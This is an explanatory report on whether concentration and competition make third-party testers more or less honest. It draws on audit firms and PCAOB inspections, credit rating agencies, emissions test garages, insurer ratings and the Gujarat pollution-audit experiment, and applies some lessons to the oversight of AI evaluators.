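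The five largest audit firms became four when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that concealed debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron, and in March 2002 the Department of Justice charged the firm with obstructing justice. Clients and partners left within months. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

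GAO followed 1,085 former Andersen clients that changed auditors. Only 13% chose a firm outside the Big Four, and one of those clients had assets above $5 billion. Andersen's collapse therefore mostly enlarged its closest rivals. The table shows the four largest firms' share of American public companies over the whole period.

| Year | Large firms | Top four's share of clients | Top four's share of clients' sales |
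|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8 | 51% | 63% |
| 1997 | 6 | 65% | 71% |
| 2002 | 4 | 78% | 99% |

The HHI reached 2,566 in 2002, well above the American threshold for high concentration.

Many small companies have since moved to other auditors. The Big Four now audit 49.7% of companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, according to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*. But they audit 89.5% of "large accelerated filers", broadly companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $700 million. In Britain, Oxera's *Depiction of Four-ever?* reported in 2018 that the Big Four had for many years audited close to 100% of the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies. Smaller firms such as BDO have since won the audits of some of the index's smaller companies.

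### Does size keep an auditor honest?

DeAngelo's 1981 paper, which defined audit quality as the chance of finding and reporting a breach, also argued that large auditors should be more honest. A new auditor has to learn the client's business, which takes both sides time and money. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the client, a surplus DeAngelo called a quasi-rent. An auditor that overlooks a fault may keep that client's quasi-rent, but if the fault comes to light, it may lose the quasi-rents from its other clients, and a large auditor has more of these to lose.

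Suppose each client is worth q a year to the auditor. The public discovers an overlooked fault with probability p, and a share λ of the auditor's N other clients then leaves. Overlooking the fault pays only if

q > p × λ × N × q, which simplifies to p × λ × N < 1.

If p is 5% and λ is 20%, an auditor with ten other clients gains q by overlooking the fault and expects to lose only 0.1q. An auditor with 1,000 other clients expects to lose 10q, so it should report the fault. The argument assumes that the firm decides as a whole, that somebody is likely to discover the fault and that clients leave an auditor that has failed.

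Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, or about 0.6% of the firm's annual worldwide revenue, so Andersen could easily have afforded to lose Enron. But the decisions fell largely to partners in Houston, for whom Enron was a vital client and who had much less to lose from a bad audit than the firm as a whole. When one of Andersen's technical experts objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the expert off the account.

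Andersen did eventually lose everything, as the argument implies it would. But it did not lose clients on a similar scale when it paid the SEC a $7 million penalty in 2001 over its audits of Waste Management. Clients probably left more because of the criminal charge than because of Andersen's reputation for poor audits.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. After the Financial Times published serious doubts, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that much of the claimed business was real. KPMG had a narrower task than EY and no earlier opinions to defend, though it was no larger or better trained.

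In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years. Some large German companies changed auditors. EY's worldwide revenue rose from $37.2 billion in the year to June 2020 to $40 billion the next year. A scandal in one country hurt the global firm much less than one would expect from DeAngelo's argument.

### The American inspectors

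Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte's favourable review of Andersen appeared around the time of Enron's bankruptcy. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then gave oversight of listed companies' auditors to a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Listed companies and securities brokers must pay a fee that covers most of its costs. An audit firm cannot reduce the PCAOB's income by taking its business elsewhere, although the SEC approves the budget and appoints the board.

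Every year, the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the others at least once every three years. In 2025 it examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). It can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing listed companies, or cancel the firm's registration, without which the firm cannot do these audits.

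The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct. CAQ, a trade association of auditors, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that inspection findings are not meant to be a full assessment of a firm. The table gives figures for the six largest firms from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

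| Firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

The Big Four did much better than BDO and Grant Thornton, which is consistent with larger auditors being more rigorous. But smaller firms may have riskier clients, and inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the inspected audits are not a representative sample of each firm's work. Size also cannot explain some of the changes in deficiency rates. Among the mid-sized American firms that the PCAOB inspects annually and that are outside the global networks, the rate fell from 52% to 18% in one year, which put them well ahead of BDO and Grant Thornton.

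### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision from the bill. The SEC instead replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to revamp both the inspections and a new quality control standard, as Cohn reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026).

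The PCAOB also brought fewer disciplinary actions, 37 in 2025 compared with 51 in 2024, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of the 2025 cases were complete before the previous chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July.

During the same period, the Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%. It had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds that chance alone explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. As circumstantial evidence, it notes that the four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all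 had the same date. EY's report, which shows the largest improvement, was the last.

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The odds calculation rules out luck, but it does not show whether the cause was better audits, more lenient inspections or a less risky selection of audits. The PCAOB's deficiency rate for foreign members of the global networks rose from 24% to 26%, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators also found a small rise. The PCAOB therefore does not seem to have become more lenient towards everyone, so either American audits improved or inspectors were easier on American firms.

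Outsiders cannot answer the question because draft inspection reports and firms' challenges to them are confidential by law. Logothetis said in October 2026 that the PCAOB was still working out what had caused the results.

A model by Gao, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Audit the Auditors*, shows what weaker inspection could cost. An auditor checks a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, and its effort β is the probability that it recognises a bad one. An inspector commits in advance to catching wrong approvals with probability a. If L is the auditor's penalty and k measures how costly effort is, the auditor's best choice is

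β = ½ × (L/k) × a.

With L/k at 0.8 and a at 60%, the auditor recognises 24% of bad projects. If budget cuts reduce a to 30%, it recognises only 12%. Halving the penalty has the same effect.

In the model, peer reviewers know more than official inspectors but decide how thoroughly to check an audit only after it is done. Investors do better with peer review if the reviewers' knowledge is good enough, and higher checking costs make official inspection more attractive. This trade-off matters for proposals to create a PCAOB for AI, since practising evaluators know more about frontier models than most officials do. But the model assumes that peer reviewers want to protect investors. Deloitte had a reason to be lenient when it reviewed Andersen, because other large firms would review Deloitte.

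### Concentration and audit quality

GAO's 2003 study found little harm from the mergers. GAO surveyed 250 of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, and 148 replied. Of those that answered the relevant questions, 88% would not consider an auditor outside the Big Four, and 94% thought they had three or fewer alternatives to their current one. Yet one study that GAO cites found that the average fee per client, adjusted for inflation, fell from $3.4 million in 1989 to $2.8 million in 1997. In GAO's simulation of a market where clients chose on price alone, the Big Four audited 64% of the companies in the sample, close to their actual 62%, so high concentration can arise even when firms compete hard on price.

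GAO found no research that directly tested whether the mergers had affected audit quality. In its survey, 43% of companies said that audits had improved over the previous decade and 18% said they had got worse. That decade ended with the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Clients' opinions are weak evidence of audit quality because clients can't easily judge an audit's quality even after buying it, and some may prefer an undemanding auditor.

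GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) repeated the exercise with a random sample of 595 companies, 73% of which replied, and a statistical model of audit fees from 2000 to 2006. The Big Four audited 98% of companies with revenue above $1 billion in both 2002 and 2006. Among companies with revenue below $100 million, their share fell from 44% to 22%. Fees had risen sharply, but in the model, factors other than concentration explained the rise. Most people GAO consulted thought audit quality had improved. More than 70% of smaller audit firms were not trying to win large clients.

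DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients left the market after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Compared with small auditors that stayed, those that left had worse inspection and peer-review reports or had avoided such reviews. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. In this case, a market with fewer auditors was more rigorous because oversight had driven out weak ones, so the finding does not support mergers between strong firms.

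More recently, Ciconte and Kitto used confidential PCAOB data on the Big Four's audits of SEC-registered companies from 2008 to 2016, as Going Concern reports. They reasoned that competition should quickly eliminate unusually high profits, so they treated profits that persist from year to year as a sign of weak competition. Audits with more persistent profits took fewer hours and were of higher quality, judged by measures such as restatements and inspection findings. Ciconte and Kitto are cautious about cause and effect. An office with unusual expertise could earn lasting profits and also do better audits, even if weak competition played no part. The study also compares the Big Four's audits only with each other, so it cannot show what would happen if there were three firms or eight.

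### Too few to punish

*Competition in the Audit Market* (Gerakos and Syverson, 2015) estimates what client companies would lose if one of the Big Four disappeared. It uses companies' choices of auditor to infer how much they value having each firm available, then calculates the effect of removing one. Clients would lose $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion in value from no longer having that option. Weaker competition would also raise audit fees by $0.47 billion to $0.58 billion a year. Public companies paid a total of $11 billion in audit fees in 2010.

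These costs would fall on companies that had done nothing wrong, which makes it hard for a regulator to close a large auditor. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping wealthy Americans evade tax, and the Department of Justice agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and other conditions. Three years earlier, the department's case against Andersen had reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four. More than 600 small auditors could leave the market without comparable disruption.

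A regulator can use penalties that do not force a firm out of the market. Germany, for example, banned EY from taking new clients, which lost EY business without forcing existing clients to find another auditor. Regulators can also punish the responsible partners instead of the firm. But some academics and others told GAO in 2008 that sparing the firm would weaken its incentive to supervise partners. A large firm has more to lose, as DeAngelo argued, but that matters less if everyone knows the regulator will not take it away.

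### Rotation, joint audits and limits on consulting

Some countries require a company to change auditors after a fixed period, so that the auditor has less to gain by pleasing the client and a successor will check its work. The European Union has generally required this after ten years since 2016, though countries may allow longer if the company invites competing bids or uses joint auditors. American law requires only the lead partners to change, every five years. Gerakos and Syverson estimated that compulsory rotation of audit firms in the United States would cost clients about $2.7 billion if required every ten years and $4.7 billion to $5 billion if required every four. These estimates exclude any benefit to investors from better audits.

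Mandatory auditor rotation has done little to reduce concentration. Italy introduced it in 1975, yet regulators there told GAO that the five largest firms audited over 80% of listed companies in 2001. A company that would not consider a smaller auditor moves from one large firm to another.

France requires two independent firms to audit a listed company with consolidated accounts and sign a single opinion. This has helped Mazars, now part of Forvis Mazars, to audit large companies alongside a Big Four firm. Joint audits can therefore support a competitor that clients would not choose as their sole auditor. It is less clear whether they make audits more rigorous. Denmark dropped a similar requirement in 2005, and researchers found no clear decline in audit quality afterwards.

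One reason may be that joint auditors usually divide the work and then review each other's part. Suppose each finds 60% of the faults in its own part, and the other's review catches 20% of the rest. Together they find 68%. Two full, independent audits would find 84% but cost far more.

Limits on consulting address a different conflict of interest. An auditor that also sells advice to a client may be reluctant to offend that client. Consulting rose from 11% of the largest firms' revenue in 1975 to 45% in 1998. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act barred auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit, and three of the Big Four sold or separated their consulting businesses around that time.

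The firms later rebuilt their consulting practices, mainly by advising companies they did not audit. *Client Consulting Opportunities and the Reemergence of Big 4 Consulting Practices* reports that consulting has overtaken auditing as the Big Four's largest source of revenue. The rules on what auditors may sell to the companies they audit removed the most direct conflict of interest but made the shortage of available auditors worse. If one of the four firms audits a bank and two others sell it services that its auditor may not provide, only the fourth is free to take over the audit.

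### Private equity and the mid-sized firms

Mid-sized firms told GAO in 2008 that they lacked the staff, reputation and, in some cases, capital to compete for large clients. Private equity could supply the capital. American licensing rules generally require accountants to control an audit firm, so investors buy only the tax and consulting business. A separate partnership keeps the audits and uses the staff and systems of the investor-owned company. New Mountain Capital bought most of Grant Thornton's American non-audit business this way in 2024.

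*Competition and Consolidation*, from the International Federation of Accountants, counts about 200 direct private equity investments by 2026 in accounting firms, which then made nearly 1,200 further acquisitions. Such mergers can create stronger competitors. *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency* (Kitto, 2019) found that when small and mid-sized American firms in the same local market merged, they spent fewer hours on audits without reducing quality. Clients that switched to merged firms were also significantly larger.

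Private equity investors want growth, and consulting usually grows faster than auditing. IFAC warns that firms they back may drop large, risky audit clients and concentrate on advice. Armanino and CLA, two mid-sized firms, began to leave the market for SEC-registered audits in about 2023, though their reasons are unclear. If other mid-sized firms follow, large companies will have even fewer alternatives to the Big Four.

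## Credit ratings, car emissions tests and factory pollution audits

If large companies have too few auditors to choose from, one remedy is to help more firms enter the market. But companies choose their own auditors, and they may prefer a newcomer because it is more lenient. Economists have studied this problem in markets where later events or repeat tests show whether the first tester was right.

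The results are mixed. Bond ratings became less reliable in industries where a third agency won more business, though later work disputes the cause. Car emissions stations passed more cars where they had more rivals. In insurance, by contrast, a new rating agency was stricter than the established one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors became much more honest after an experiment stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

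### When honesty pays

A client-paid tester usually gives something up when it reports a fault. Let g be its gain from one lenient report, such as the fees of a client that would otherwise leave. Let p be the chance that somebody later exposes the report as wrong, and let V be the value of the future profits that the tester would then lose. Honesty pays if

p × V > g.

Suppose p is 5%, g is $4 million and V is $100 million. One lenient report has an expected cost of $5 million, which is more than g, so the tester does better to report the fault. Then new firms enter, win some of the tester's clients and force it to lower its fees, which cuts V to $60 million. The expected cost falls to $3 million and leniency becomes profitable, although the tester's staff and methods haven't changed. This happens once V drops below $80 million.

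DeAngelo took the profit per client as given when arguing that large auditors have more to lose. Competition can reduce both that profit and the number of clients an auditor has.

V includes only the profits that the tester would lose if exposed. A monopolist might expect $150 million in future profits but lose only a fifth of them after a scandal, because its clients still need a certificate and cannot get one elsewhere. V is then $30 million, and the expected cost of leniency is $1.5 million. One or two rivals would give those clients an alternative, so a little competition can make a tester more honest, even if further competition makes it less honest.

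Entry can also change g and p. A client that can easily find another tester can threaten to leave more credibly, which raises g. But if rivals examine the same client and publish different findings, p rises too. In the example, if entry cut V to $60 million but raised p from 5% to 8%, the expected cost of leniency would be $4.8 million and honesty would again be more profitable.

### Fitch and the older rating agencies

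A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The scale runs from AAA down to D, and a rating of BBB− or better counts as investment grade. Many pension funds and money market funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so one step on the scale can decide who can buy a bond.

Investors once paid for ratings, but the agencies switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. In 2008 S&P charged most corporate borrowers up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500. At the full rate, S&P would have earned $212,500 for rating a $500 million bond.

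S&P and Moody's dominated the credit rating market until Fitch, a much smaller agency, grew through a series of mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. The growth was uneven. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, for example, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in most kinds of transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this variation to compare the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave in industries and years where Fitch was strong with those they gave where it was weak, after allowing for general differences between industries and between years.

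The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better. The figure was one in nine after Becker and Milbourn adjusted for lasting differences between companies and changes in their accounts. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17. The effect was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which benefit most from a good rating.

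The ratings also became less informative. This matters because generosity alone would do little harm if every investor knew about it and adjusted for it. Becker and Milbourn found that the link between ratings and bond yields, which reflect investors' own view of the risk, was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch had about 31% of ratings than in industries where it had about 13%.

S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch was weak, companies below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch was strong. These ratios are imprecise because the data contained only 186 defaults, 40 of them by investment-grade companies.

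Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had simply grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict. Accounting figures predicted default about as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak. Fitch's share also did not follow growth in an industry's debt or profits. They also found that competition was linked to higher ratings when they used only Fitch's 1995 market position to predict its later growth.

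Simple opinion shopping is an unlikely explanation too. S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, whether or not the borrower pays, so a company could refuse to pay for a bad rating but not prevent its publication. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition most likely reduced the future profits that had given the agencies a reason to be accurate.

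Their finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the effect of Fitch's market share and, after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, finds no evidence that competition inflated ratings. The two analyses explain a pattern in past data differently, and no experiment exists that could settle which explanation is right.

The effect may also depend on which agency is growing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so the older agencies did not simply copy it. Pressure from regulators also made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business.

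### Emissions tests that drivers can shop for

The market for vehicle emissions tests is much less concentrated. Most American states that test cars use private garages. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 27 states that license many competing firms, 11 that run their own test sites, one that does both and one that licenses a private monopoly.

Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests because a failure means paying for repairs, while most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. They also learn immediately whether a garage is strict, so a reputation for leniency can attract customers. A rating agency, by contrast, needs investors to believe that it is accurate.

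Bennett et al. (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, tested whether competition makes garages more lenient, using data on 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. They drew on economic theory suggesting that a monopoly can be less corrupt than two competing firms, because its customers cannot threaten to go elsewhere. They found that garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

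The finding about lost customers shows that garages with more rivals had a stronger reason to be lenient, although newer, cleaner cars in areas with many garages might also have raised pass rates. In the model, nearby competitors raise g, the gain from passing a car that should fail. This effect may be especially strong where rules restrict price competition, because garages then have fewer legitimate ways to attract drivers.

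Pierce and Snyder describe lenient inspectors who retest a borderline car until it passes, which may or may not be illegal. Others commit fraud by testing a cleaner car in its place or diverting the exhaust away from the equipment. Automotive Fleet (2011) reported that New York authorities arrested four inspectors in August 2011, accusing them of issuing more than 7,000 certificates for untested cars.

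The arrests followed an undercover investigation by three state agencies. If an inspector tests a clean car under another car's number, the garage's records may look normal. To catch this, a regulator may have to send in a car with a known fault. Such checks raise p for every garage, because none can tell which customer is an investigator.

### When a new rival is stricter

A.M. Best rated the financial strength of American insurers for decades with almost no competition. S&P entered this market in the late 1980s. It had full ratings on 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and on more than 250 by the end of the decade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) compares the two agencies' standards.

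Doherty and colleagues used public data to estimate each insurer's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. An insurer had to be safer to earn a given grade from S&P than to earn a similar one from A.M. Best. Insurers that sought a second rating from S&P also tended to be better than average for their A.M. Best grade. The researchers corrected statistically for this self-selection to separate S&P's stricter standards from the higher quality of its clients.

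Strictness was probably a good way for S&P to attract these clients. Suppose three insurers share the same A.M. Best grade, with insolvency risks of 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%. Buyers who see only the grade would assume each has the average risk, 0.4%. The safest insurer would gain from a second rating that distinguished it from the others, but only if the new agency refused to give the riskiest one the same grade. Buyers would learn nothing new from a lenient second rating, so the safest insurer would have no reason to pay for it.

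Insurers paid for these ratings, so client payment alone cannot explain why competition seems to have worked badly in bond ratings. A more important difference is that insurers needed to impress corporate buyers and brokers. A company that insures against a large loss wants to know that the insurer will still be solvent when the company makes a claim, and many brokers will not recommend an insurer with an A.M. Best grade below A−. Ordinary motorists and homeowners take less notice of ratings, partly because state guarantee funds protect them if their insurer fails.

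In the bond market, a rating can be valuable simply because it satisfies a rule. Before July 2005, the Lehman bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings, so a bond with one rating just above the investment-grade boundary and one just below it counted as junk. The index then added Fitch and began using the middle of the three ratings, which meant that an investment-grade rating from Fitch could move that bond up to investment grade. The borrower would benefit even if no investor thought Fitch had learned anything new.

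Fitch rated bonds on average 0.2 steps higher than other agencies rated the same bonds, which fits this explanation. However, Becker and Milbourn cite research that did not find that Fitch gave higher ratings at the investment-grade boundary, where a generous rating would have been most useful. Rules that refer to ratings clearly create a demand for leniency, but it is less clear how far Fitch met it.

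S&P's entry also seems to have improved A.M. Best, the older insurance rating agency. Doherty and colleagues found that A.M. Best responded by disclosing more information. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators did through their capital standards. A tester that clients pay can therefore be stricter than the official rules when its ratings affect how much business those clients win.

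A newcomer can also charge the people who use the results. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to rate them too. S&P's ratings then became more responsive to changes in a company's credit risk. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so S&P might have started to watch some of them more closely anyway. But the model predicts this result if a second, independent opinion makes it more likely that somebody will expose a lenient rating.

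*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. In the model, more business from one client means a larger g.

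Charging investors for ratings also causes problems. Copying has become even easier since the 1970s, so an agency will struggle to make all of its readers pay. Investors who already own a bond may also prefer a generous rating, because a downgrade would reduce its value.

| Market | Who paid the newcomers | Whom they had to convince | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds (Fitch) | Borrowers | Borrowers, and investors bound by rating rules | The older agencies' ratings rose and predicted default less well, though the cause is disputed |
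| Car emissions (local garages) | Drivers | Drivers | Pass rates were higher where garages had more rivals |
| Insurers (S&P) | Insurers | Corporate insurance buyers and brokers | The newcomer was stricter, and the older agency disclosed more |
| Corporate bonds (Egan-Jones) | Investors | Investors | S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk |

The number of firms also differed. S&P's arrival gave insurers a choice of two main agencies instead of one, while Fitch's growth took the bond market from two to three. Doherty and colleagues cite an HHI of 3,495 for credit ratings as a whole in 2008, equivalent to fewer than three equal firms. Becker and Milbourn think that reputation works best as a safeguard when competition is modest, which fits both cases. But the four markets differ in too many ways to show that two testers are better than three. They more strongly support a simpler rule,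 that competition helps when the newcomer's customers gain from an accurate result.

AI developers could fall on either side of this rule. A developer that needs a report only to comply with a law is much like a driver who needs an emissions certificate. One that sells to hospitals or banks may be more like an insurer, if those customers can tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one and are willing to buy from another developer.

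### The pollution audits in Gujarat

A regulator can also stop the tested party from choosing its tester. Duflo and colleagues tried this in a two-year experiment with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants.

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had needed an outside audit every year. They chose and paid their own auditors. The scheme had several safeguards:

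- Each four-person team had to have relevant degrees and obtain a new certificate every two years.
- A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year.
- An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.
- The board could withdraw an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports.

Despite these rules, plants reported paying an average of only about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit. An auditor had to visit three times a year, take air and water samples, and have a laboratory analyse them. This would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800) for a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave most of them only a cursory review.

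The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed audit system, and the other 240 continued under the old one. The reformed system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
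- Staff from engineering colleges re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

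Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also re-tested some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously low.

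The reformed system cut the share of auditors' readings that falsely showed compliance by about 80%, from 29% to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-tests.

These results also allow a rough estimate of rigour. Under the old system, 44.3% of the re-tested readings exceeded a limit, but auditors reported only 15.5% as over the limit. Their rigour was about 35% if every violation they reported was real, and lower otherwise. In the reformed group, the figures were 38.5% and 33.1%, so rigour was at most about 86%.

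In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants in the reformed group than at plants that paid it directly. The reform therefore did more than attract better auditors. Most of these firms evidently knew how to measure pollution. Under the old system, the main problem was that auditors misreported measurements or did not take them, and more technical training would have done little to fix that.

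Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than in the comparison group. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when their readings are capped.

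The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They also risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The board ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter or a citation if an honest auditor reported it.

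Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner water and air. They stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions and are far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested all the parts together because it had too few plants to test each one separately. The evidence for individual parts is therefore weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

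| Part of the reform | Expected effect in the model | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowers g, because the plant cannot dismiss a strict auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Lowers g, and raises V if the work is profitable | None, though extra income alone cannot explain the results |
| Random re-tests | Raise p | Tentative |
| Bonus for accuracy | Rewards honesty directly | Fairly strong, but not from random assignment |

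The evidence is strongest for the bonus because it began a year after the other parts of the reform. Pollution readings in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. They jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while readings in the other group stayed flat. Something else that happened at the same time could explain the jump, but only if it affected just the plants in the reformed group.

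Auditors had already become more honest in the first year, when their pay did not depend on accuracy, so assignment, the central pool and re-testing together had an effect without the bonus. Re-testing may also have mattered by itself. After the engineering colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors whose clients there had recently been re-tested reported more accurately at other plants under that system. They had apparently realised that somebody might check this work too.

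Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make audit reports accurate. Audit firms that worked under both systems could have spent the extra income on better measurements everywhere, but they kept reporting differently in the two groups. Without re-tests, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings.

Each part of the reform closes a loophole that the others leave open. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, despite occasional re-tests. If a regulator assigned auditors but let plants bargain over the fee, the fee could again fall below the cost of doing the audit. Without re-tests, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor with little risk.

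In the model, good re-testing can keep a much smaller firm honest, or one with many more competitors. If a 20% chance of a re-test meant a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure cost a tester all its future profits, a tester with g at $4 million would be honest whenever V exceeded $20 million, rather than the $80 million needed with p at 5%.

This weakens the argument that testers need large future profits to stay honest. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, even when clients pay. But they say recent American history suggests that even a very concentrated market needs regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable. They also found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, so at least a few plants valued an honest report before the reform.

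### What limits the transfer to other markets

In 2015 the pollution board began assigning auditors at random in its regular audit scheme. The experiment's measurements end in 2011, so they cannot show whether auditors stayed honest as they got used to the new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the staff who do the re-tests could eventually collude with the auditors. A permanent scheme would need to rotate the re-testers or check their work.

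The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy or try to influence whoever managed the pool. The experiment also could not make plants take part. Under both systems, around three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year, in some cases because they disputed that the rules applied to them. Assigning an honest auditor achieves little if the worst polluters can avoid being audited.

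Pollution is also easier to re-test than many other risks. The auditors and the engineering colleges used the same standard procedures to measure the same substances, so a large and consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of dishonesty. Two honest AI evaluators, however, might reach different conclusions because they used different prompts, or because the developer updated the model between tests. A bonus for agreeing with a re-test could make AI evaluations worse, because an evaluator that found a fault with a new method would lose money if the re-tester used the old one. Planting known faults would be a fairer test, though it would measure only how well evaluators find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

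Random assignment also needs enough competent testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and any of them could do the standard measurements. If only one or two evaluators can run a particular test of frontier AI, choosing randomly between them would change little, and choosing from a larger group would sometimes select an evaluator that could not do the job. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a pool from which AI auditors would receive work according to their expertise. This would avoid bad matches, but a developer could often guess which evaluator it would get.

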